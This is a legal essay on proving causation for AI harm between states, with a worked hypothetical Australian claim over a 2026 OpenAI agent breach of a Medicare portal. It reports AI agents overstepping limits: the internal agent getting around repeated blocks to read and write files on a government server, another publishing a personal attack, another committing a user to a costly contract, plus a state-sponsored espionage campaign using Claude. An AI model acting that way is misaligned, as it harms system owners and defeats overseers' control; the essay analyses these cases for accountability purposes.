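Contributions to AI harm have no common unit like a tonne of carbon, so a claimant may look for a substitute that someone already measures. Computing power is tempting because developers need huge amounts of it to train the most capable models, and researchers can estimate where it is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited recent estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent.

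A state's share of computing power does not measure its share of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, but the same chips can screen patients for cancer or help a criminal write malicious software. Safeguards also make a large difference. Suppose state A has 75 per cent of the computing power and its models answer 750 million requests a day, while state B has 15 per cent and its models answer 150 million. If one request in a million to A's models leads to harm, and ten in a million to B's, then B's models cause 1,500 harms a day and A's cause 750, even though A has five times the computing power.

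The location of the chips may also point to the wrong state. A developer can rent chips abroad, and a criminal who downloads an open model can run it at home.

Computing power is more informative about threshold harms, because it helps identify which states had developers near the threshold. A claimant could use it to choose a respondent, but would need other evidence to show what difference that respondent's breach made.

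A count of users by country shows where people use AI models, but not where the models are developed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, with adoption in the global South far behind the global North. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models. If a court assigned responsibility for harm to the states where developers are based, nearly all of it would fall on the United States and China, while assigning it by use would spread it across the world, including to the claimant.

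Climate scientists face the same choice when they decide whether to attribute emissions from making exported goods to the country that made the goods or the country that bought them. In the 2022 study, attributing these emissions to the buyer's country instead lowered the damage linked to China by 9 per cent and to Russia by 15 per cent, and raised the damage linked to the United States by 1.5 per cent. The choice could change almost the entire result for AI.

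Incident counts come closer to measuring actual harm. The OECD and researchers at MIT both track AI incidents, and the European Commission has drafted a template for companies to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. But a simple count gives a chatbot's bad advice the same weight as a hospital shutdown. It also makes states that require companies to report incidents look worse than states that don't, because more of their incidents are on record. A court that treated the count as a share of responsibility would reward states for not requiring reports.

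Incident reports are more useful if a claimant reads them individually. A thousand detailed reports could show which models criminals used, how they got past the safeguards and what each victim lost. The claimant could add up losses from actual attacks without needing a national total for all AI activity.

### Can a court rely on a scientific panel?

Lawyers separate general causation (whether something can cause a type of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused a particular injury). Asbestos can cause cancer, but a worker must still connect their own cancer to asbestos in their workplace. In climate cases, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has largely settled general causation. The ICJ treated its reports as the "best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change".

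Part of that authority is political, because governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports. Viñuales notes that the link between emissions and climate change therefore has political as well as scientific consensus. Disputing a finding in court is awkward for a state whose own delegates accepted it.

The two main international assessments of AI are much younger.

| Body | What it has published | Who stands behind the findings |
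|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six full assessments, the latest completed in 2023 | Scientists, with governments approving the summaries |
| *International AI Safety Report* | First report in January 2025, an update that October and a second report in 2026 | Independent experts, at the request of 30 countries |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Preliminary report in July 2026 and a thematic brief in September 2026 | 40 experts acting in a personal capacity |

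Thirty nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the first edition. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report cites the 2026 edition. A respondent could therefore argue that agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it appears.

The UN panel has the more official origin. Minkara explains that the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 for terms until February 2029. But the panel's preliminary report carries a disclaimer that the findings do not represent the views of the UN or of any government. The members broadly agree with the report but need not endorse every point. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it would be little help with a claim over an autonomous weapon.

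The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientific panels need both freedom from political influence and enough political legitimacy for governments to use their work. A court depends less on political legitimacy, because it can accept a well-supported finding that no government has approved. The main effect of lacking approval is that the respondent is freer to contest the finding with its own experts.

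The findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could help a claimant prove some things more than others. The panel has documented that criminals use AI to assist cyberattacks and that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions. Together with the Hugging Face brief, this is probably enough to show that AI agents can break into real systems. It does not show how many of a country's cyberattacks would have failed without AI, which a claimant would need to prove in a claim over thousands of small losses. On biological weapons, the panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise required, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. The Hugging Face brief does not predict a severe loss of human control.

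A claimant will also want evidence that links harm to decisions a government could have regulated. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, highlights a helpful sentence in the panel's preliminary report identifying design and deployment decisions as "the primary drivers of harm". He complains that much of the rest of the report undermines that sentence, because the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build it. The sentence appears beside a discussion of targeting and amplification, so it would support a claim about manipulative content better than one about a cyberattack.

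The panel found only thin evidence of how well existing governance measures work in practice, and this is the finding most likely to help a respondent. A government accused of failing to require safety tests could cite it to argue that nobody knows whether the tests would have prevented the harm. The panel has listed the effectiveness of such measures as a possible subject for a future brief, and according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. Good evidence on which safety rules work would help claimants more than a better estimate of who owns the computers.

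## Does a user, an attacker or an AI agent break the chain of causation?

In the hospital example, a criminal chose to attack after the respondent failed to require safety tests. Even if the claimant can prove what those tests would have achieved, the respondent will argue that the criminal's choice was an intervening act and that responsibility passes to the criminal. If this defence always worked, a breach of the duty to prevent would hardly ever lead to compensation, because the duty mostly concerns harm done by private people.

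The Articles on state responsibility contain no separate rule on intervening acts. Courts consider such acts under legal causation, as one reason an injury may be too remote from the breach.

### Direct, proximate or foreseeable

Crawford's *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* reprints the official commentary on Article 31, which lists phrases that tribunals and states have used to describe a close enough causal link. A German-American claims commission looked for a "proximate cause" in 1923. In 1991, the UN Security Council made Iraq liable for "any direct loss" from its invasion of Kuwait.

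The International Law Commission left open the choice between directness, foreseeability and proximity, which matters a good deal when a third person is involved. Buchan (2026) compares the three in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, drawing on decisions about reparation. Directness is simple to apply, but it leaves out indirect effects, which are common in computer attacks. On a strict reading, any criminal's decision would break the chain. Buchan finds proximity more generous but too vague to give predictable results. He prefers foreseeability, which depends on what a reasonable state in the respondent's position would have foreseen in the ordinary course of events. Under this test, a third party's act breaks the chain only if it was not reasonably foreseeable.

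Arbitrators have used foreseeability this way before. The first *Naulilaa* award, in 1928, dealt with an uprising that followed Germany's attack on a Portuguese colony. The rebels chose to rise, but the arbitrators held that Germany should have foreseen the uprising as a "necessary consequence" of its operation. In the 1956 *Lighthouses* arbitration between Greece and France, the tribunal found that the damage was neither a foreseeable nor a normal consequence of an earlier evacuation.

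A claimant before the ICJ must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal nexus and cannot simply substitute foreseeability for it. But the Court held Albania responsible in *Corfu Channel* for mines that somebody else had laid, so a nexus can be direct even if someone else acted in between.

The claimant's best argument rests on the purpose of the broken rule. If a state has a duty to guard against a certain kind of act, it cannot use that act to excuse its failure to do so. The militant students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were at first acting on their own, yet Iran was fully responsible for the hostages' detention from the moment it failed to protect the embassy.

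This argument applies only to the dangers that the duty covers. Suppose a state should have required tests of whether a model could break into networks, and the untested model instead tells patients to take the wrong dose. The argument does not apply here because the tests were never meant to catch dosing errors.

A state found to have breached its duty to prevent harm has less room to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The duty covers only risks that the state knew or should have known about, so a court that finds a breach has already found the danger foreseeable, at least in general terms. The state can still argue that the harm that occurred was of a different kind.

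### Iraq and the other side's bombs

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition of states drove its army out early in 1991. The Security Council set up the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) to decide claims for the resulting losses. Iraqi soldiers did much of the damage, but looters and coalition pilots did some too.

The UNCC's governing council settled most of the argument over third parties in advance. The UN Compensation Commission's *Criteria for additional Categories of Claims* (1992) listed five sources of loss for which Iraq had to pay:

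- military operations or the threat of them "by either side", from 2 August 1990 to 2 March 1991
- people leaving Iraq or Kuwait, being unable to leave, or deciding not to return
- acts of Iraqi officials and agents in connection with the invasion or occupation
- the breakdown of civil order in either country
- hostage-taking and other illegal detention

Under these rules, Iraq remained responsible even when the immediate cause of a loss was a coalition air raid or a looter's decision to rob a shop. But the governing council excluded losses from the trade embargo against Iraq. Foreseeability does not explain the difference, since sanctions were at least as predictable a result of the invasion as looting. The document gives no reason for the exclusion, but one possibility is that the embargo hurt traders in many countries, whose claims might have exceeded the money in the fund. The word "direct"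 did not settle the matter by itself, so the governing council had to choose which consequences Iraq would pay for.

Iraq tested the rule in the claim over Kuwait's burning oil wells. According to the Kuwait Oil Company, Iraqi forces had detonated 798 of its 914 operational wellheads, leaving 603 on fire and 45 gushing oil. Crews from ten countries took until November 1991 to put out the last fire. The company claimed about $951 million for this work. Iraq answered that allied bombing had caused the fires and broken the chain of causation.

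According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel* (1996), the panel accepted that allied bombing might have caused part of the damage, but found that Iraqi explosives had directly caused most of the fires. It added that the source of the rest made no difference, because Iraq was liable for damage from military operations by either side.

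The panel awarded $610,048,547 and deducted nothing for the bombing. Nearly all the difference between the claim and the award, about $338 million, was for costs that the panel moved to the company's other claims because it could not verify them in this one. It also rejected $2.8 million in payments to the company's own firefighters, who would apparently have drawn their salaries even without an invasion. The panel therefore used a but-for test to exclude a cost that the invasion had not caused, but it did not reduce the award merely because another cause had contributed to the same fires.

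Claimants lodged about 2.7 million claims with the UN Compensation Commission (UNCC), seeking $352.5 billion, and about 1.5 million succeeded, according to UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022). The awards totalled $52.4 billion, about 15 per cent of the amount claimed. Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, and the UNCC's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022) then declared the Commission's mandate fulfilled after nearly 31 years.

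A state claiming for AI harm can cite all this to show that the deliberate acts of other governments and ordinary criminals need not break the chain of causation, but the respondent has good answers. The Security Council had already declared Iraq liable, and the panels applied a list that the governing council had written for them. Iraq had also started a war, while a government that fails to require safety tests is at worst careless. The Security Council is also very unlikely to impose a similar scheme on the United States or China, because each can veto its decisions.

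### Criminals with cheap models

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. Many of them relied on cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

Reports like this make it hard for a government to say it could not have foreseen criminal misuse. But the same finding weakens the claimant's case on factual causation. If the criminals used familiar methods, the respondent can argue that they would have broken into the hospital's systems without AI, only more slowly. The claimant would then need evidence that the added speed or lower cost mattered, for example that a gang attacked two hundred hospitals in a week when it could previously have attacked only five.

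Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the breach. A warning published in November 2026 is weak evidence of what was foreseeable when a model was released in 2024, so the claimant would have to find out what the respondent's officials had read by the release date.

With an open model, several people may act between the release and the attack. For example, one removes the safeguards, another sells access to the altered version, and a third uses it to attack a hospital. A court that counted the steps would find this chain long, but under a foreseeability test the number of steps matters less than whether a reasonable government would have expected each one. People began removing safeguards from open models soon after developers started releasing them, so a government would struggle to argue that this step was unforeseeable.

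Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, made a similar argument in March 2026 about states that deploy AI in their own cyber operations. Attackers have well-documented ways of corrupting or deceiving AI systems, and a state that fails to prepare for them can't easily call their use an unforeseeable intervening act. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. The argument seems to apply at least as well to a government that supervises developers, since its duty is to anticipate what other people will do.

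That leaves the respondent a real defence in some cases. Suppose the regulator required tests against every known way of getting round a model's safeguards, and an attacker then invented a new one. The respondent would probably not be in breach, so the court might never reach remoteness. If the respondent had neglected the tests, it could still argue that they would not have caught the new method. Both arguments are stronger than the claim that a criminal's free choice ends everyone else's responsibility.

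### A second state as the attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations worldwide and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

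Suppose one of those organisations was a ministry in a third country. Its government could bring a claim against China as the attacker, if it could prove that China was behind the group, and perhaps against the United States for failing to supervise the developer. The United States would reply that it had no control over a foreign intelligence service's deliberate decision to attack.

That reply is weaker than it sounds. In 1991 coalition governments deliberately bombed Iraqi positions, and the UNCC still held Iraq liable for damage from their operations. The International Law Commission's view that other causes do not normally reduce reparation also covers the acts of other states, though the Commission thought the case for full reparation was even stronger when the other cause was a private person or a natural event. A claim is therefore harder to win when the other cause is a second state,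 but it may still succeed.

The United States would do better to argue about the facts. An intelligence service has skilled staff, time and money, and may have its own models, so it is much more likely than a criminal gang to have succeeded without Claude. The replacement defence is therefore strongest here. The claimant would also have to identify what the American government should have required Anthropic to do. The company found the campaign through its own monitoring and closed the accounts, so a general complaint about a lack of monitoring would fail. A more promising complaint might be that a rule requiring earlier detection would have stopped the group before it reached the ministry.

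The disclosure affects later claims more than this one. After November 2025, no government with a leading developer on its territory could plausibly say it had not considered misuse by foreign states. A claimant that sued only the developer's government would also face the absent-state objection, because the court might have to rule on the attacker's conduct.

### When no human decided

An AI agent can do harm that nobody chose. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Another agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had given it broad freedom and did not review the post. The break-in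 at Hugging Face and the 2026 Medicare breach in Australia were far more serious.

In such a case the respondent has no attacker to blame. An intervening act is conduct by another legal person, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The respondent has to argue instead that the agent's behaviour was so unpredictable that the harm was too remote.

Just Security puts this view most simply, noting that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms and not for the "perhaps unpredictable" actions of AI agents. A respondent could also cite the 2017 *Burlington* award against Ecuador, in which the tribunal said that legal causation may be absent if an injury came from an unusual chain of events. If an agent starts with a request for meetings and ends up with a sponsorship contract by a route nobody had imagined, the chain of events seems unusual in this sense.

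Buchan comes close to the opposite conclusion. He asks whether a state breaches the UN Charter's ban on the use of force when its own AI system does something violent that nobody intended, and argues that neither intention nor negligence is necessary. Part of his evidence is China's response to the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which followed from an outdated map. China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Buchan also relies on recent government statements about cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand, for instance, count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected".

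If a state can be responsible for harm it didn't intend, the test for causation has to keep it from being responsible for every accident. Buchan illustrates his foreseeability test with a surveillance drone that crashes abroad in a storm. The state that sent the drone is responsible if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if the storm was a freak event.

Buchan then applies the test to unpredictable systems. A state that deploys AI without adequate testing cannot say what it will do, so the state should expect almost anything, and nearly all the harm that follows is reasonably foreseeable. He extends this to a system that starts launching attacks even though its developers never gave it that ability. As far as he knew when he wrote, the technology was not yet that advanced. Since then, agents have broken into real companies' systems during tests.

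Critics of foreseeability say that almost anything can be foreseen, so the test leads to "infinite liability". Buchan replies that the test is objective and therefore has limits. His examples suggest that those limits depend mostly on how careful the state was. He says that a state can be responsible even if it took every reasonable precaution, but he excuses a state whose system had passed thorough tests that met industry standards before an attacker found a way to trick it. This reintroduces something like a negligence test, which matters little to a claim based on the duty to prevent, where care is already the standard.

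A larger difficulty is that Buchan writes about breach and expressly leaves reparation aside. He also has in mind a state using its own system. An air force can test the drone it is about to send, whereas a regulator oversees thousands of products that other people built, and it would be harsh to treat every fault in those products as foreseeable. A narrower version of his argument still works. If a government let developers release agents without anyone checking how they behave when something blocks their task, it should not be able to rely on its own ignorance of that behaviour.

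Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. No one could have predicted that a particular agent would sign a particular contract in Davos, but it was common knowledge by 2026 that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and spend money or enter systems without permission. Yao discusses a proposal that courts should assess foreseeability at this general level. He accepts that this approach can establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not help a court divide fault between user and developer. This limitation is serious in a private lawsuit, but less so at this stage of a claim between states, where the first question is whether the respondent's own failure is closely enough connected to the harm.

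California's AB 316 already prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. An international court would not have to follow that law, but it might well take the same approach, because accepting the defence would reward governments for allowing the least predictable systems onto the market. The unpredictability argument should succeed mainly when an agent causes a kind of harm that no one had reported or warned about.

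### The victim's own security

The respondent may gain more by pointing to the hospital's carelessness than by blaming the attacker. Article 39 requires a court to take account of any "wilful or negligent action or omission" that contributed to the injury, whether by the injured state or by any person or organisation for whose losses it is claiming. A government therefore cannot recover more for a careless hospital than the hospital could if it brought the claim itself.

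The test is whether the victim failed to take due care of its own property or rights. The carelessness need not be gross, and its effect depends mainly on how much it contributed to the damage. In the Delagoa Bay railway dispute, which ended in 1900, the arbitrators reduced what Portugal owed because of the railway company's own failings. But a victim does not have to react perfectly. When Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, the ship waited at Kiel for some time before taking another route. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, found that the captain had acted reasonably.

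The UK cyber agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. A respondent will quote this to argue that the hospital's poor security, not the missing safety tests, caused the shutdown.

A victim's weak defences should not usually defeat the whole claim. Governments know that many hospitals run old equipment and have small security teams, so a careful regulator would expect a dangerous model to encounter weak defences. A court would deny compensation altogether only if the victim's conduct accounted for the entire injury. Carelessness is more likely to reduce the award. If a hospital lost $10 million after ignoring an urgent security update for eight months, a court might attribute 30 per cent of the loss to that neglect and award $7 million. Article 39 contains no formula, so the court would have to use its judgment to set the percentage.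 If the update had come out only two days before the attack, the court might deduct nothing.

A separate rule on limiting losses covers what the hospital does after the attack, and it can also help a victim. In the oil-well claim, the UNCC's panel said the company was "not only permitted but indeed obligated" to take reasonable steps to reduce the damage, and it awarded the cost of fighting the fires. A hospital could likewise claim the reasonable cost of emergency repairs and of moving patients elsewhere.

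If the claimant government never set security rules for hospitals, the respondent can treat that as an omission by the injured state. The claimant's own evidence may support this argument. To prove that the respondent should have foreseen a wave of cheap AI attacks, the claimant will rely on public warnings, which its own ministries could have read as easily as the respondent's.

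## How would a claim over the 2026 Medicare breach run?

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running in-house broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI has admitted this, and both sides know the date and roughly what the agent did, so Australia would avoid much of the argument a claimant usually faces. But the known loss is small. The claim examined here, by Australia against the United States, is hypothetical, and Australian ministers directed their public complaints at OpenAI.

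### From the break-in to the warning

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese said on 24 September, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), that the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them. It then read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

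The breach happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and emailed a warning to Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) counts 54 days from the breach to its discovery and another 30 to the warning.

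Australia was also slow to respond. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff read it a day and a half later. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian.

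OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access. Albanese likewise knew of no individual affected by the breach. After his press conference, however, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the June activity went beyond Medicare. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government has not made the findings of its own review public, so the public account of the damage may be incomplete.

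### What did the United States fail to do?

OpenAI is a private company, and Cory Alpert writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion Washington ordered the intrusion. Australia would therefore have to base its claim on an omission. It could allege that the United States failed to make developers test agents under supervision, contain them during internal work, or report incidents promptly.

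The duty to prevent covers only significant harm, and the United States would quote Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the incident "relatively minor", to argue that the breach falls below that threshold. The claim could still survive, because under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, the harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The overall risk matters too. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions" of agent runs, and if one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, two billion runs would produce 20. Australia could use the 2025 climate opinion's reasoning about combined risks, although it would again face the difficulty that the Court was discussing the environment.

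Australia would find it harder to show what American officials knew, or should have known, before 18 June. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. Those warnings went to managers, not to the government. The Hugging Face break-in came in July, a month too late to put anyone on notice of the Medicare one. But it came before OpenAI's 30 days of silence in August and September, so Australia has better evidence of foreseeability for the late warning than for the intrusion.

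The United States could also point out that Australia had no duty of this kind either, which matters because due diligence depends partly on what comparable governments were doing. Australia's review, published in November 2026, recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the document creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. This is probably the best American defence on breach. Australia would reply that the state where the developers are based owes more care because it has more to supervise and more power to do so.

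An arbitration the United States won in 1872 would count against it if it argued that its officials had no legal power over internal experiments. The arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for failing to stop private shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy. They rejected Britain's defense that its law gave the government too little power to act.

The fact that hacking is already a crime would not help much either. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that unauthorised access offences fit AI agents badly, because a prosecutor has to prove what the company itself intended or knew. A developer that is merely careless is unlikely to commit such an offence, so the criminal law gives it little reason to take care.

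### Which rule would have kept the agent out?

A rule requiring safety tests before a model's release, the omission in the hospital example, would not have prevented this breach, because the models broke in during training and evaluation, before OpenAI had released them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on internal use and "enforceable containment" as a gap in regulation separate from pre-release evidence. Australia should likewise plead the lack of those controls as a separate omission.

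Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. Disconnection would have prevented this breach, but OpenAI had given the agent a research task that needed the internet, and international law does not forbid such tasks. A court would more likely consider lighter restrictions. OpenAI could have let the agent read pages but not send commands to a server, or had software stop it and alert a person after several blocked attempts. The second restriction seems well suited to this case because the agent got in only after being blocked repeatedly.

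Experts could test this if OpenAI had kept the exact model and Services Australia had kept a copy of the portal as it stood in June. Suppose they give the agent the same task 1,000 times without restrictions and it breaks in 200 times (20 per cent), then repeat the exercise with the automatic stop and it breaks in 10 times (1 per cent). By the formula used for the hospitals, the chance that the automatic stop would have prevented the actual entry is (20 − 1) / 20, or 95 per cent. If there was an 85 per cent chance that OpenAI would have obeyed an American rule requiring the stop, the chance that the rule would have prevented the entry is about 81 per cent. Few claimants against a negligent regulator could hope for such a high figure, and it might satisfy even the Srebrenica test.

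The outcome then depends on whether the law required containment in June 2026. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal safeguards to Australian lawmakers in October. This is some evidence that such measures were practicable, but weak evidence that a government had to impose them four months earlier. The United States would say that due diligence at the time demanded, at most, that developers review their logs and report what they found. On that view, the agent would still have got in, and Australia would have a claim only over the delay.

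### The late warning

A reporting rule cannot prevent the first break-in, so the late warning needs a separate counterfactual, namely what would have happened if Australia had been warned on time. How much time Australia would have gained depends on when the reporting period starts.

| Rule the United States might have imposed | Latest date for the warning | Days saved out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 September (actual) | 0 |
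| Report within 15 days of discovery | 26 August | 15 |
| Report within 72 hours of discovery | 14 August | 27 |
| Check logs within a day, then report within 72 hours | 22 June | 80 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, so a strict reporting deadline would save less time than a duty to look for breaches. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it waited the other 30 days because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule requiring a short first report, with details to follow, would have removed that reason for waiting.

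Australia would separately have to prove what harm the lost days caused. The hole in the portal stayed open all summer, which was a real danger because anyone else who found it could have used it. The cyber security minister, Tony Burke, said in November that AI had cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). But no public evidence shows that a second intruder got in, and a court does not compensate a state for a risk that never led to harm. At most, Australia might show that the delay made the investigation more expensive, for instance because some of its own records had expired.

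Suppose a criminal had used the same hole to steal records on 20 August. The warning could still have come too late under the 15-day rule, but under the 72-hour rule it would have come by 14 August. At the pace it showed in September, Services Australia would then have confirmed the hole around 19 August. The two rules could therefore lead to opposite results on causation, and the main issue in the case would become the five days Australia needed to confirm the hole.

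If American officials knew of the intrusion before 10 September and stayed silent, Australia could rely on *Corfu Channel* instead. Early in the case, Australia should ask when OpenAI told any American agency about the intrusion.

### A small bill

Australia's main loss was the work of finding out what had happened. Stone asked how much staff time the response took and whether the government needed outside help, and nobody could tell him.

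The *Trail Smelter* tribunal refused to award the cost of investigations, but it did so because of the wording of its treaty. In 2018, the ICJ ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $236,000 for its expenses, including some for inspecting the damage. But it held that a state usually cannot recover its officials' regular salaries, only extra pay or the cost of extra staff. Existing staff at Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, did much of the work on the Medicare breach.

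Australia's claim for the cost of fixing the vulnerability is also doubtful. Burke observed that AI finds vulnerabilities but does not create them. Australia would have had to fix this one whenever it learned of it, and learning of it from OpenAI cost much less than learning of it through a theft would have. Australia has a stronger claim for the cost of removing the agent's files and checking the server, because the intrusion made that work necessary.

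Suppose the response cost A$3 million: A$1.6 million for regular salaries, A$500,000 for closing the security hole, and A$900,000 for overtime and outside experts. If Australia won on everything else, it could expect to recover only the last of these, about A$900,000. The United States would try to reduce that sum under the rule on the victim's own carelessness, because the agent had needed no account or password to make the server carry out its instructions. Marles said the review had found Australia's cyber defences to be strong, and the United States would ask to see that review.

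Australia should seek satisfaction rather than money, because a declaration that the United States broke its duty, or an official apology, would fit the injury better. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) contains the company's apology, but the United States would owe its own. If American law still left internal agents unsupervised, Australia would gain most from cessation, which requires no proof of damage.

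Australia would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of ICJ jurisdiction in the 1980s. Because the two countries are close allies, Australia would more likely raise the claim in a diplomatic note, and the claim's legal strength would matter mainly as bargaining power.

### Whose logs, and which copy?

Stone writes that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of petabytes of logs, and one petabyte would fill about 4,000 phones. Services Australia has only whatever requests the server recorded and the files the agent left behind.

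It is hard to tell from the server's end who the visitor was. The server records an internet address and a series of requests. If the address belongs to a cloud company, it may show only where somebody rented a computer. A model is a file of numbers, and a company can run thousands of identical copies at once, each with different instructions and tools. The style of the requests proves little, because every copy writes in much the same way, including copies that other customers run.

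The best method is to match OpenAI's logs with the server's records. OpenAI said the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. If the log for one run contains the command that created the file, and the server holds a file with the same name and contents from the same minute, the identification is close to certain. OpenAI has in effect conceded the point, and it offered "supporting evidence" in its first email. A company's admission does not bind the United States, but a court would give it weight because it was against OpenAI's interest.

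Australia could attribute the system to OpenAI by tracing the breach to any copy under the company's control, but to prove causation it must identify the exact run, because it has to know which safeguards that copy lacked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of an incident into those within the system, such as its training data, those in its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and errors in how the agent understood its task. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The type of cause could decide the claim. If a hidden instruction on a website had sent the agent into the portal, there would be an attacker after all, and the United States could argue over foreseeability as it would in the hospital case.

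Australia has limited ways to get this material without OpenAI's consent. A parliamentary committee can question executives who agree to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded at one such hearing that it had mishandled the incident. Police can ask their American counterparts for help. Under an agreement in force since 2024, Australian authorities can also order American service providers to hand over certain data in serious criminal cases, but records of a company's own experiment may not qualify.

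If the case reached the ICJ, the court could call on the United States to produce documents and formally note a refusal. The United States might answer that it does not have the logs. Australia could reply that an American authority can obtain them from a company based there, and could ask the court to let it rely more on inference, as the court let Britain do against Albania. Inference works poorly if the records are gone, so Australia should have asked OpenAI in writing on 11 September to preserve the model, the logs and the agent's instructions.

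### What reporting laws add

Incident-reporting laws could provide some of this proof, but current ones are poorly suited to the Medicare breach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The term covers death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. It probably doesn't cover an agent that got past a foreign server's blocks and injured nobody. The Act also exempts the reports from California's public records law, so Australia could not use that law to obtain one.

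The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and has them keep the documentation for at least five years. Such a retention rule helps a claimant more than quick notice does, because an international case can easily begin after a company would otherwise have deleted its logs. But the EU's duties mainly concern models on the European market, and OpenAI's agent ran on a non-public model. The report would also go to the AI Office rather than the Australian government.

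Neither law clearly obliges a developer to keep the full record of every internal run, and neither gives a foreign victim a right to see it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices that designers of such a system must make, including who receives the reports, how severe an event must be to require one, how to enforce the duty, and what happens after a report. A system designed only to inform the developer's own regulator can work well domestically and still leave an injured state with no evidence to put before a court.

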